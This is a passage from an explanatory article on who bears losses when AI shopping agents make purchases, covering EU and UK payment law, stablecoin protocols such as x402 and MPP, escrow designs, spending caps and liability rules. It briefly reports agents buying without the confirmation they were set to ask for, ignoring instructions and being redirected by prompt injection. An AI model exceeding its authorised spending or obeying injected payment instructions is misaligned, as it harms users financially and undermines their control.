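- A payment of up to €30 can go through without the check, until the skipped payments reach €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which count the bank uses.
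- The user can put a shop on a list of trusted payees at the bank.
- Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee need the check only once.
- Companies with low fraud rates can skip the check on payments that look safe, up to €500.

Another route is a payment that the shop starts under earlier permission. But regulators may not count a payment as started by the shop when an agent picks a new shop, because the buyer's side starts the purchase.

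If the bank doesn't require the check and the payment turns out to be unauthorized, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. This gives banks a good reason to require the user to complete the check for large purchases at unfamiliar shops. In effect, the law already requires a kind of approval, but only of the amount and the payee.

The EU is replacing these rules. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but the transition is long, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would have given payments started by shops the same refund right as direct debits, which customers can generally reverse within eight weeks without giving a reason. If that right applied to agents' standing orders, users could get their money back even for a misjudged purchase.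 They might still owe the shop, because a refund from the bank doesn't cancel the contract of sale.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment companies, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing special ones. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including the use of agents that act for consumers. The review didn't itself change who pays for an agent's mistake.

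### Section 75

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also gives British credit card users a claim against the card issuer, which is liable alongside the merchant for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The price of the item must be more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can go straight to the issuer, even if they have already paid the card bill.

The limits apply to each item. If an agent buys two pairs of shoes at £60 each, neither qualifies, although the order comes to £120. The user needs to put only part of the price on the card, so a £50 deposit on a £900 sofa makes the issuer liable for the whole claim, which can include other losses the breach caused.

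Section 75 covers purchases from foreign sellers and, unlike the American rule on claims against card issuers, has no distance or unpaid-balance limit.

Like the American rule, though, it applies only if the merchant is at fault. If the agent buys £150 hiking boots that the shop falsely described as waterproof, the user can claim from the issuer. The user has no claim if the shop said the boots weren't waterproof and the agent missed it.

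As in the US, buyers can lose the right if they load money onto a wallet that the agent spends later, because this breaks the link the law requires between the buyer, the card issuer and the seller. Debit cards don't qualify, so people who pay with them have to rely on chargebacks.

### The Digital Fairness Act

None of these rights is aimed at the company that runs the agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper from the Brussels research center CERRE, concluded that existing EU rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the risk of a wrong purchase. A new EU law on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It compensates for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on the wrong filter.

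The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), presented on November 11, is a proposal for a regulation on unfair practices toward consumers. It would replace the directive on that subject and add rules for digital markets. Article 26 deals with software that can conclude contracts for its users. The law firm William Fry describes it in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, the consumer must choose one of three settings:

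- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price
- confirm none

The consumer can change the setting at any time. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade article, that the agent must show key information, including the price and the trader's identity, before asking for confirmation. The provider must also give the consumer a lasting record of the chosen setting. This record would show whether the agent had to ask for confirmation, but not what the user had asked for.

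Any provider that has a conflict of interest, or is paid for proposing a contract, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has opted out of confirmations. William Fry notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to stop for confirmation each time. The rule puts the burden of the conflict on the company that has it, which seems right. But it wouldn't cover the errors that Allouah and colleagues found, such as a model's bias toward the top row of a page, because merchants don't pay for that bias.

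Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose research the Commission drew on, welcomes the rules on shopping agents as filling a gap in EU law (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*). He also likes the proposal's rule on free trials, under which a paid contract would begin only if the consumer expressly confirmed it when the trial ended. That would prevent charges when an agent starts a free trial and nobody remembers to cancel it. But the rule doesn't cover trials that cost a token €1, which an agent could easily sign up for.

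Article 26 sets out what the provider must ask and disclose, but not who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing. If the provider had followed the rules, a user who chose not to confirm any purchases and received the wrong filter would have no claim under the article.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice and give access to existing remedies, including compensation. If an agent was set to confirm every contract but bought eggs without asking, as Operator did, the user could claim against the platform instead of arguing with the bank about consent. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

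Nobody can rely on these rules yet, because Parliament and the member states haven't taken positions and may change Article 26 considerably. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and Busch and colleagues' publisher cites a timetable that would make them fully binding by 2030 at the latest. According to Legal 500, the proposal's recitals state that consumers don't waive their rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one. That supports the view that the 14-day right already survives when an agent does the buying, but it also treats the agent's purchase as the consumer's own, which favours banks.

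### A family vacation and a pair of shoes

The family in Wagman's story of the $5,000 vacation would be little better off if they lived in Paris or London, because they couldn't withdraw from the bookings for flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. For the flights, they might be worse off than Americans. US rules generally require airlines to offer either free cancellation or a free hold on the fare for 24 hours when a customer books at least a week ahead, and Europe has no general equivalent.

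Booking a package might have helped. If one company sells the flights and hotel together, EU and UK law let the traveler cancel before departure for a reasonable fee, or transfer the trip to someone else. The fee may still be most of the price. But an agent that saves $50 by booking the parts separately can give up these rights without the user knowing they existed.

The family could also argue that the order isn't binding because of how it was placed. EU law requires the order button to make clear that clicking it means paying, and the consumer isn't bound if it doesn't. Unlike the right of withdrawal, this rule covers flights and hotels. In a 2022 case about hotel rooms reserved through Booking.com, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. An agent that orders through a payment protocol may never press a labeled button, but a court could easily find that a wallet's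 approval screen served the same purpose.

The claim over the missing checked bags is stronger. If the airline's agent concealed the change and each ticket cost more than £100, a British credit card user could claim from the card issuer under section 75.

The same agent might make the same kinds of mistakes when buying a €90 pair of shoes, such as misreading the size, ignoring an instruction to ask first, or choosing an ugly pair because it was at the top of the page. In each case, the user can return the unworn shoes within 14 days and get the €90 back, less perhaps €7 for postage. If the agent had ordered them with the user's initials on the heel, the user would probably have to keep them.

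## What protects the payer where there are no chargebacks?

When an agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, the payer depends almost entirely on limits set before the payment and the seller's goodwill after it. Sales law still applies, so a consumer in Paris who receives the wrong shoes can return them within 14 days however the agent paid. But if the shop ignores the return, a stablecoin user has to pursue the shop for a refund, while a card user can ask the card issuer to take the money back.

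### Purchases too small for a card

Cards work well for buying a $38 filter but not for buying a two-cent database lookup. Fortytwo, which sells an escrow service for agents, cites a card fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, which for this lookup is about fifteen times the price. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of $0.50 for agents' card payments and $0.01 for stablecoin payments.

Accounts are another obstacle, because a new customer of a web service normally has to register, choose a subscription and enter a card number, and these steps need a person. An agent looking up which filter fits a refrigerator may need a single answer from a parts database it will never use again. It may also pay another program, for example to translate the refrigerator's manual. Software delivers these products within seconds, so the user can't refuse delivery or send them back.

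### One x402 payment, step by step

The crypto company Coinbase started x402, a protocol named after the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". In July 2026, the Linux Foundation announced a new governing body for it with 40 member organizations, according to PYMNTS's *40 Finance and Tech Giants Unite to Standardize Agentic Payments*.

A payment begins when an agent requests something from a web service, such as weather data. The service replies with code 402 and a list of payments it accepts. In the sample reply in the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes*, one option is a tenth of a cent in the stablecoin USDC. The reply also contains a 60-second timeout and the seller's address on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records the tokens.

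The agent picks an option and signs an authorization with the secret key to its wallet. The sample authorization in the specification *Exact Scheme* contains the payer's and seller's addresses, the amount, start and end times 65 seconds apart, and a random number used only once (a nonce). It has no field for what the agent is buying.

The agent then repeats its request with the signed authorization attached. The seller's server usually passes this to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the balance, the amount, the times and the nonce, and simulates the transfer. Cloudflare explains that the facilitator never holds the money. It also can't change the amount or the recipient without invalidating the signature.

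Finally, the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server sends the agent the weather data with a receipt. Coinbase's *FAQ* puts settlement at about one second and describes the payment as irreversible. Unlike with a card, the user can't void the payment while it's pending and has no issuer to ask for a chargeback. The user gets the money back only if the seller sends it in a new transfer.

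The nonce prevents anyone from collecting on the same authorization twice. According to Avalanche, another blockchain that supports x402, the USDC contract records each nonce and rejects a repeat. But the agent can still sign a new authorization for a bill it has already paid, and the agents tested by Chen and colleagues paid about half of these repeated bills. One optional extension helps servers recognize duplicate requests, and another provides signed receipts of the agreed terms. Both help against accidents, but a dishonest seller can leave them out.

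With x402's "upto" option, the agent signs a maximum amount and the seller charges for actual usage. The seller measures that usage, so a cautious user should treat the maximum as the price.

### The Machine Payments Protocol and its card option

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. An MPP payment also starts with a 402 reply, but the server can offer several payment methods, including stablecoins, cards and Bitcoin. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* gives typical prices of $0.01 to $0.10 per request.

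Visa wrote the specification for one of the card options (Visa (2026)). According to MPP's *Card*, the agent gets a single-use payment token, which is encrypted so that only the seller's server can read it. The server decrypts the token and charges it through the ordinary card network. Sellers who use Stripe can accept Shared Payment Tokens instead.

MPP's makers expect card payments to keep using the card provider's existing systems for fraud and disputes. The user therefore keeps chargebacks, though these seldom cover the agent's own mistakes. Stablecoin payments through Stripe have no dispute process. Stripe's *Stablecoin payments* justifies this by saying that the risk of fraud is low because the customer authenticates the payment. That is a reasonable response to claims of theft, but it doesn't help a customer who paid for something that never came.

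The user's rights can therefore depend on which payment method the agent chooses. Sample code in Stripe's *MPP* shows a seller offering the same service for $0.50 by card or by stablecoin. A user who wants to be able to dispute the charge can tell the agent to prefer the card, but Stripe's card option isn't available for payments below $0.50.

MPP also has sessions for long series of tiny payments. The agent deposits money in a reserve, then sends the seller a signed voucher with each request. The seller collects the total later, and the rest of the deposit returns to the agent. The sample code in MPP's *Refunds* caps the deposit at 10 tokens, or about $10, so the session can't cost more than that.

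### Which protections remain?

The wallet's balance is the firmest limit, because a stablecoin transfer can't overdraw it. An agent with $20 in its wallet can lose at most $20, unless the wallet refills automatically.

A cap on each payment catches absurd prices. PolicyLayer's *What is the x402 Exact Payment Scheme?* describes agents that sign for a very wrong amount. PolicyLayer's software detects these errors by comparing the payment with preset limits. Amounts have six decimal places, so an agent might be wrong by a factor of ten thousand. xpay, a competitor, also offers rules on recipients, times, categories and total spending.

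Such rules work only if every payment has to pass through them. If the agent holds the wallet's key and can sign a payment elsewhere, it can bypass the company's software, even by accident. It's safer to put the limit in the wallet itself, as *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes. In this design, a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, controls the wallet and rejects any payment that would exceed the limit, even if the agent has signed it.

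The expiry time stops a seller from holding an authorization and collecting on it next week. A payment goes through in about a second, and the expiry time offers no protection after that.

A list of permitted recipients can stop a prompt injection from sending money to a stranger, but it also blocks the unfamiliar services that make these protocols useful. A user might therefore allow any recipient for payments of a few cents and require a listed one above a dollar. Someone has to check who owns each listed address, since a blockchain address doesn't identify a business.

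After the payment, the user can ask for a refund. MPP has no refund procedure for single payments, so each service decides for itself. MPP's guidance is that sellers should send refunds only to the address that paid, which prevents a thief from redirecting the money. But if an agent creates a wallet for one task and then deletes the key, nobody can spend a refund sent to that wallet.

### A loop that costs $400

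In this invented example, an agent pays a data service $0.02 per request. A fault makes it discard each answer and ask again, and it does so 20,000 times. Here is how its protections would respond:

| Protection | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | $0.05 | Every payment passes |
| Expiry time | 60 seconds | Every payment passes, because the agent signs a new authorization each time |
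| Permitted recipients | The data service is on the list | Every payment passes |
| Wallet balance | $500 | Every payment passes, and $100 is left |
| Overall cap | $10 a day | The wallet refuses further payments after the first 500 |

Without the overall cap, the user loses $400. At one payment a second, the loop takes about five and a half hours to spend that much, so it could run overnight. MPP's makers say sessions respond in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to spend it in about half an hour.

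Nobody would dispute a single two-cent charge, but the user could ask the service to refund the whole $400. A decent service might agree, because 20,000 nearly identical answers probably cost it little. However, it delivered every answer, so it has no clear obligation to refund anything. Paying by card might not have helped either, because the service provided what the agent bought. If the agent had made 100 requests to each of 200 services, the user would have to ask each one for a $2 refund.

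A rule against identical requests might catch this loop earlier, but it would miss a loop in which the agent changes a word each time. The overall cap works in both cases because it limits total spending, whatever the reason for it.

The cap must also count payments the agent has signed but the seller hasn't yet collected. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe a similar problem for a company that guarantees sellers' refunds. If a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit, a hundred simultaneous offers of $1,000 could each pass the check and push the total to $190,000. They propose reserving the money when the company makes the offer. An agent's wallet can do the same by deducting each payment from the budget before signing it.

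### A freeze doesn't return the money

Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them. Circle, for example, can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. Issuers use this power mainly against sanctioned users and the proceeds of crime, usually because a court or the police asked, so it doesn't replace a chargeback.

Freezing the tokens leaves them at the seller's address, where neither the payer nor the seller can use them. The payer has no standard right to demand a freeze, no deadline for an answer and no claim to the tokens unless a court or the issuer grants one. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, also probably doesn't cover every stablecoin wallet.

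Stripe automatically converts agents' stablecoin payments into ordinary money for its sellers, so someone else may own the tokens by the time a payer complains. Freezing them would then punish a person who had nothing to do with the sale.

### Adding reversal with escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. On a blockchain, the third party is usually a smart contract, but someone still has to tell it whether the seller delivered.

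x402 gained a specification for this in May 2026, when its maintainers accepted a proposal by a developer at x402r, a project for refundable payments (A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*). Suppose an agent orders a $30 research report. According to the specification, *Scheme*, the agent signs for at most $30 and the money goes into escrow. After the seller delivers, a party called the capture authorizer either releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer. If it does neither by the deadline, the buyer can take the money back. Even after releasing the money, the capture authorizer can order a refund until a second deadline.

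The buyer's protection depends on who acts as the capture authorizer. The seller's server proposes one, though the buyer can refuse to sign. If the seller controls the authorizer, the buyer can reclaim money that nobody released, but otherwise depends largely on the seller's willingness to give a refund. An independent arbiter would protect the buyer better, and x402r adds one for contested payments.

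A refund after release also needs a new source of money, because the payment has by then left escrow, according to Base, the blockchain that Coinbase founded. If the seller has emptied its account and nobody else guarantees the refund, an arbiter's decision in the payer's favor is unlikely to get the money back.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for a blockchain company, propose a way to fund refunds for larger purchases such as hotel rooms. In their design, refunds come first from the seller's account, then from reserves withheld from earlier sales, and finally from a pool that the system's operator maintains. The operator stops accepting new sales from a seller whose possible refunds exceed a limit.

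They also address a timing problem. If the hotel confirms a room just as the buyer reclaims the money, the hotel has sold the room for nothing. They therefore require:

*confirmation deadline + safety margin < escrow expiry ≤ end of the hotel's hold − clock error*

The margin is under five minutes. It includes 60 seconds to send the payment instruction, 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it, 30 seconds for clock differences and some time for the payment to become final. If a hotel holds a room until 6:00 p.m., the escrow could expire at 5:59 and the hotel would have to confirm by 5:54. If the operator's delay causes the seller a loss, the operator compensates the seller.

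Who confirms delivery depends on the type of purchase. For most travel and shipped goods, the operator's software signs a statement that the seller's system reported a booking or shipment. The signature proves that the software made the statement, but the statement could still be false. The contract then pays the seller, and the buyer has a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge the payment before an arbiter. For freelance work and other purchases that depend on taste, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter rules.

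This would have changed little for the family in Wagman's story of the $5,000 vacation. The hotel 40 minutes from the beach would have confirmed the booking, and the contract would have released the money. Any refund would then have followed the hotel's own cancellation terms, because the design leaves the refund calculation to the seller's system. The family still couldn't have gotten a refund for the flights on the wrong weekend, which were nonrefundable. Holding the money until the buyer accepts the result would protect against more of the agent's misjudgments, but few hotels would agree to wait until checkout for a payment that depends on whether the guest liked the location.

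### Delayed settlement

Delayed settlement is mainly meant to save fees, not to give the user time to object. Coinbase charges $0.001 for each payment after the first 1,000 in a month, which is as much as the sample weather data costs. With x402's batch option, as in an MPP session, the seller collects payment for many signed vouchers at once. Circle offers a similar service that adds up payments and settles the net amounts.

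The signed voucher still commits the buyer. If an agent signs 500 vouchers for useless answers, the user can't cancel them, even before the seller collects. The user gets back only the part of the deposit that the agent hasn't signed away. Fortytwo's escrow service likewise returns the unspent remainder when a job costs less than expected. This protects the user against overpaying but not against buying the wrong job.

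### What is in use in 2026?

| Substitute | Who decides a dispute | Cost | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402's refundable option | The capture authorizer | A fee within limits the buyer signs | Specification accepted in May; Coinbase's software kit didn't list it in August |
| x402r | An arbiter | Depends on the arrangement | Available on Base, but its use is unclear |
| Circle's Refund Protocol | A mediator | Depends on the arrangement | Published in 2025, but its use is unclear |
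| ACP escrow | An evaluator | Platform and evaluator fees | Yes, for jobs between agents |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | The operator, then an arbiter if the buyer objects | 1.5% in its example | A design without measured results |
| Batches and sessions | Nobody | Very low per request | Yes |

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a contract that holds stablecoin payments and lets a third party settle disputes. Circle wrote at the time that the lack of refunds made stablecoins more like cash than like modern digital payments.

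*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents' activity on blockchains, has the clearest evidence that escrow is actually used. It describes x402 payments that go into a shared escrow contract called ACP (unrelated to the OpenAI and Stripe protocol with the same initials). The contract later pays the agent that did the job, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. An evaluator that earns more by approving work has a reason to approve bad work, so it is worth checking how the evaluator is chosen and paid before relying on this arrangement.

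In the example by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the 1.5% fee on a $512.40 purchase is $7.69, which leaves the seller $504.71. The fee would be about $15 at the card rate Fortytwo cites, so escrow could be affordable for a hotel room. But if an arbiter charged even $1 per case, a dispute over a two-cent request would cost fifty times the payment. For tiny payments, it would make more sense to put a whole session's budget in escrow and have the arbiter rule on the session. That still wouldn't help a user whose agent bought 20,000 correct answers it didn't need.

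### Instant bank transfers

An agent with access to a bank account could also pay by instant transfer, which is usually final too. On the US systems FedNow and RTP, the sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't force its return as a card network can. Consumers still have their legal rights against the bank if a thief makes the transfer.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000. The rule doesn't cover disputes with honest sellers, so it wouldn't help if an agent used the wrong filter when buying from one. It's less clear whether the rule applies when the fraudster fools only the agent and the customer never sees the payment.

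## Can limits and refunds replace approval of each purchase?

Limits and refunds can replace a person's approval when an agent buys cheap goods that are easy to return. They are a poor substitute when a purchase is expensive and nonrefundable, or when a mistake costs the user something other than money. The argument for dropping approval altogether goes like this:

1. The harm from a bad purchase is mostly lost money.
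2. A cap limits how much money the agent can lose.
3. Somebody notices the mistake in time to act on it.
4. The user can then get the money back at an acceptable cost.
5. So the user doesn't need to approve each purchase.

### The case for letting the agent buy

If an agent needs approval for every purchase, its user has to be awake and near a phone to catch a price drop. Wagman argues that such an agent is "a faster checkout button, not an agent," and expects the approval requirement to disappear.

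An agent can still save the user most of the time a purchase takes, even if the user has to approve it. Finding a filter for an old refrigerator might take a person 20 minutes, while approving the cart takes perhaps 30 seconds. Approval is a bigger burden when the agent makes many small purchases. Unlike a spending cap, it probably also gets less reliable with repetition, because someone who has approved 39 correct carts has little reason to check the next one closely.

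The card industry also has a commercial reason to make purchases safe when no person approves them. Card networks earn fees when people pay by card, so they lose business if bad purchases put people off using agents. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a paper for banks from the network's consulting arm, distinguishes "assisted commerce," in which a person gives final approval, from autonomous payments, which it calls the next frontier. It cites figures showing that visits to shops from AI tools have at times risen by 4,700%, and warns that banks that delay may lose their role in customers' payments.

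But in the same paper, Visa calls for new ways to verify what the user intended and new rules on liability for purchases made while the user is absent.

### Harm that isn't money

Suppose the family in Wagman's story of the $5,000 vacation was traveling to a wedding, and the agent booked flights for the wrong weekend. If they noticed in time, they could book again, probably at a higher price. After the wedding, they could get a full refund but would still have missed it.

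Other purchases can do physical harm. An agent might order a phone charger that overheats, or cereal with nuts for a child who is allergic to them. A spending cap doesn't prevent this, since dangerous products are often cheap, and a tight budget could even lead the agent to choose a badly made imitation.

Agents also disclose information as they shop. Booking a flight can require a passport number, and an order from a pharmacy can reveal an illness. Returning the goods doesn't delete the data. Approval at checkout may also come too late, because the agent may have entered the details while filling the cart. It's safer not to give the agent this data until it needs it.

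A card limit doesn't cover everything an agent can spend. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents logged in to customers' accounts may make unintended purchases, change the account or use up frequent-flyer miles. An agent with a $100 card limit could still spend 60,000 miles. United also notes that passengers must personally acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. That step is meant to make a person answer, so no spending limit could replace it.

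The best reply is that few purchases are like this. Buying paper towels takes little thought, and a user can tell the agent to ask before it buys medicine, shares an identity document or books anything for a fixed date. But the agent has to recognize these cases, and an agent that misreads a product page may also misread the risk. A category lock can block purchases from airlines, hotels and pharmacies without relying on the agent, but it can't block the nuts in a supermarket order.

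### How much does a cap really limit?

A cap has to be at least as high as the most expensive purchase the user wants, so it protects least on the largest purchases, such as the $5,000 vacation.

Separate caps for separate tasks reduce the problem. If the agent has one card for groceries with a $100 limit and another for the vacation, a mistake with the groceries can't use up the vacation money. The user can close the vacation card as soon as the agent has booked everything. Approval is still worth the trouble for the vacation itself.

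The price of a purchase can also be a small part of what it ends up costing. If an agent buys the wrong $38 filter and it leaks, it might ruin a floor worth thousands. A $50 limit would stop the second payment on a one-year gym contract at $40 a month, but the user could still owe the remaining $440. Here too, the user can require approval, in this case for any contract longer than a month, but that works only if the merchant's page states the length clearly enough for the agent to notice it.

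### Who reads the statement?

If an agent buys the wrong refrigerator filter, the card statement shows $38 paid to an appliance shop, just as the user expects. To find the mistake, someone has to check the model number on the box against the refrigerator. If the agent sends a gift to a relative or groceries to an elderly parent, the person who opens the parcel may not know what the user asked for.

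When a fault repeats, the loss grows until somebody checks:

*Loss before anyone notices = purchases per day × average price × days between checks*

If an agent sends $25 of groceries to an old address every day, a user who checks weekly loses up to $175 before refunds, and one who checks every 30 days loses up to $750. Disputing an order can take weeks and doesn't stop the agent, which can place another order within seconds unless the user pauses it.

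It could help if the agent announced each order and placed it an hour later unless the user objected. The delay would hardly matter for a filter, but it wouldn't work for concert tickets that sell out in minutes, and a user who is asleep can't object. Requiring approval for the first order of each kind, and again after any change of address, protects better against repeated mistakes. The user would then have a chance to catch the old address on the first day.

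Neither a later check nor approval reveals that an equally good filter cost $20, unless the user sees the alternatives.

### Somebody still pays

A chargeback moves the loss from the user to someone else but doesn't undo the mistake. A user whose agent bought the wrong refrigerator filter still needs the right one. Because users don't bear the loss, easy refunds can make agents look safer to them than they are. An "acceptable cost" has to include what merchants and card issuers pay, because they will eventually try to recover it through prices and fees.

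Insurance could spread these losses. Suppose 100,000 customers of one agent platform each spend $1,000 a month, the agent gets 3% of purchases wrong by value, and customers fail to recover 40% of the money. (All these figures are invented.) The unrecovered loss is:

*100,000 × $1,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = $1.2 million a month*

An insurer could cover that for $12 per customer a month, plus its own costs. But one faulty update that causes a mistake in every purchase for a month would cost $40 million at the same recovery rate, or almost three years of those premiums. The recovery rate would probably fall too, because thousands of customers would ask the same shops for refunds at once.

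The platform can reduce this risk by giving each update to 1% of customers first. A fault that spoiled all of those customers' purchases for a month would cost $400,000. The platform could also notice a sudden rise in returns that no single customer would see. Staged updates don't help if the fault takes months to appear or comes from a merchant's page that every agent misreads.

### When is it worth asking?

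Each of these objections supports asking about some purchases, and none supports asking about all of them. For losses in money, the choice comes down to this comparison:

*Ask if: error rate × share of errors the user would catch × cost of an error > cost of asking*

If 30 seconds of the user's time is worth 25 cents and the user would catch half of the errors, the average gain from asking is:

| Purchase | Cost of an error to the user | Gain from asking if 3% of purchases are wrong | Gain if 0.5% are wrong |
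|---|---|---|---|
| $80 household item that the user can return | $15 in postage and time | $0.23 | $0.04 |
| $80 nonrefundable ticket | $80 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| $600 nonrefundable flight | $600 | $9.00 | $1.50 |

Asking for approval isn't quite worthwhile for the household item, even with the worse agent. It is worthwhile for the ticket only with the worse agent, and for the flight with either. Asking about flights would cost more than it saved only if the agent got fewer than about one in 1,200 wrong.

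A sensible default would let the agent buy familiar, returnable goods within a budget and make it ask before large nonrefundable purchases. It should also ask before unusual purchases, such as a first order from an unknown shop, because errors are probably more common in them. Users who get fewer questions may also read them more carefully and so catch a larger share of the errors.

The formula helps with the wedding only if the family can put a monetary value on missing it. When a mistake could do that kind of harm, the agent should ask for approval before paying.

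### Who should bear the remaining losses?

If agents buy some things without asking, someone has to pay for their mistakes. The US has no federal law that fully divides responsibility among an agent's developer, the business that deploys it and the user, according to Eastmoney's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese report on Wall Street's restrictions on agents. Wagman suggests deciding in advance who is responsible, based on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

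| Who pays | What that party can prevent cheaply | How it would probably react | Pressure to build careful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Vague instructions, such as a missing model number | Write clearer instructions, set lower caps or stop using agents | Weak, because users can't compare agents' error rates |
| Agent platform | Misread pages, invented features and repeated payments | Test more, ask more questions and charge for the risk | Strong |
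| Merchant | Unclear descriptions and hidden fees | Improve its pages, raise prices or block agents | Indirect, and only if it can tell careful agents from careless ones |
| Issuer | Theft and sudden bursts of charges | Decline more payments, or demand repayment from platforms | Indirect, through its bargaining power |

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, says customers who authorize agents must take responsibility for them, according to Eastmoney. He is partly right, since only the user knows which refrigerator is in the kitchen, and adding its model number to the request takes ten seconds.

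Making users bear the losses works badly when the same small error affects many people. Suppose an agent misreads a common type of product page, and a million users each lose $4 a year. Hardly anyone would spend an hour complaining about $4. A $500,000 fix would prevent $4 million of losses in its first year, but the platform has little reason to make it unless it has to pay for those losses.

Even when the user's instruction was vague, the platform can often prevent a mistaken purchase at the lowest cost. An agent told to buy "a replacement filter" can ask for the refrigerator's model, which costs the platform almost nothing. But the agent can't know that the user dislikes a brand if the user never said so, so the user should bear the loss when it buys that brand.

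Making platforms pay for every loss would encourage users to give careless instructions and make false claims. To discourage this, users could bear a small share of each loss, such as the return postage. Platforms might also ask users to approve every cart so that they can blame the user for mistakes, which would bring back the approvals the rule was meant to replace. To avoid this, the user's approval should protect the platform only against mistakes that a careful person could have seen on the screen.

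Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems sympathetic to making developers pay. According to Eastmoney, he told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that AI labs shouldn't get immunity and that holding developers responsible for their products is the best way to ensure safety. But he was speaking about AI in general and didn't say who pays for a wrong filter.

For purchases outside the recorded instructions, the issuer should probably refund the user first and then recover the money from the platform. The user already has a relationship with the issuer, and the issuer is much better able than a single customer to make a platform pay. Merchants should pay when their pages mislead the agent.

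None of these rules deals well with an agent's divided loyalty. OpenAI doesn't currently take a cut of purchases, according to Constantin, but Wagman expects business models to change and wants platforms to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Banks have noticed the same worry among consumers, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). If an agent chooses the $38 filter over the $20 one because the seller pays a commission, few users would ever dispute the purchase. Holding the platform liable for mistakes won't prevent this, so the user needs to know about the commission.

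### The chip-card precedent

Wagman's precedent is the card industry's switch from magnetic stripes to chips. A thief could copy a stripe onto a counterfeit card, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy much less useful. The networks encouraged banks and merchants to upgrade by changing who paid for certain counterfeit fraud. If a thief used a copied stripe from a chip card at a shop whose terminal couldn't read chips, the merchant's side paid. If the bank hadn't put a chip on the card, the bank paid.

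A similar rule for agents could make the platform pay if it doesn't supply a signed mandate, and the merchant pay if it receives one and ignores it. The rule would be easy to apply because records show whether the platform sent a mandate and whether the merchant checked it, just as they show whether a terminal could read chips.

But unlike a chip, which makes a card harder to counterfeit, a mandate doesn't make an agent better at reading product pages. A platform could adopt the right file format, escape liability and keep using an error-prone model. Liability would therefore have to depend on whether the purchase matched the mandate, and even that test wouldn't catch a mandate that the agent itself had filled in wrongly.

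Networks could impose the chip rule because banks and merchants had already agreed to follow network rules. Networks have less power over an agent that a user runs at home. Wagman also doubts that private standards will settle liability, since every company that helps write them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. These are good reasons for legislation, at least for consumers' purchases.

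### Businesses that keep agents out

Some companies have avoided the question by refusing to deal with outside agents. United announced on November 11, 2026, that it would restrict unauthorized personal agents on its website and app and through travel agencies. It also reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the ban (Cross, 2026, *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*). A user could therefore lose a seat even if the agent booked the right flight.

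Banks have mainly blocked agents from customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan stops outside agents from logging in or acting on accounts, and that Dimon cites security risks. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bank of America has told customers never to share their passwords with agents. An agent that pays with a card token doesn't need to log in to the bank, so these blocks don't necessarily prevent ordinary card purchases.

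In *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026), Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, says the firm sees a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. Schwab lets clients trade through some AI models that connect through channels it controls, but the models can't move money. By contrast, its rival Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could let outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each one.

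Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court lifted the injunction on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

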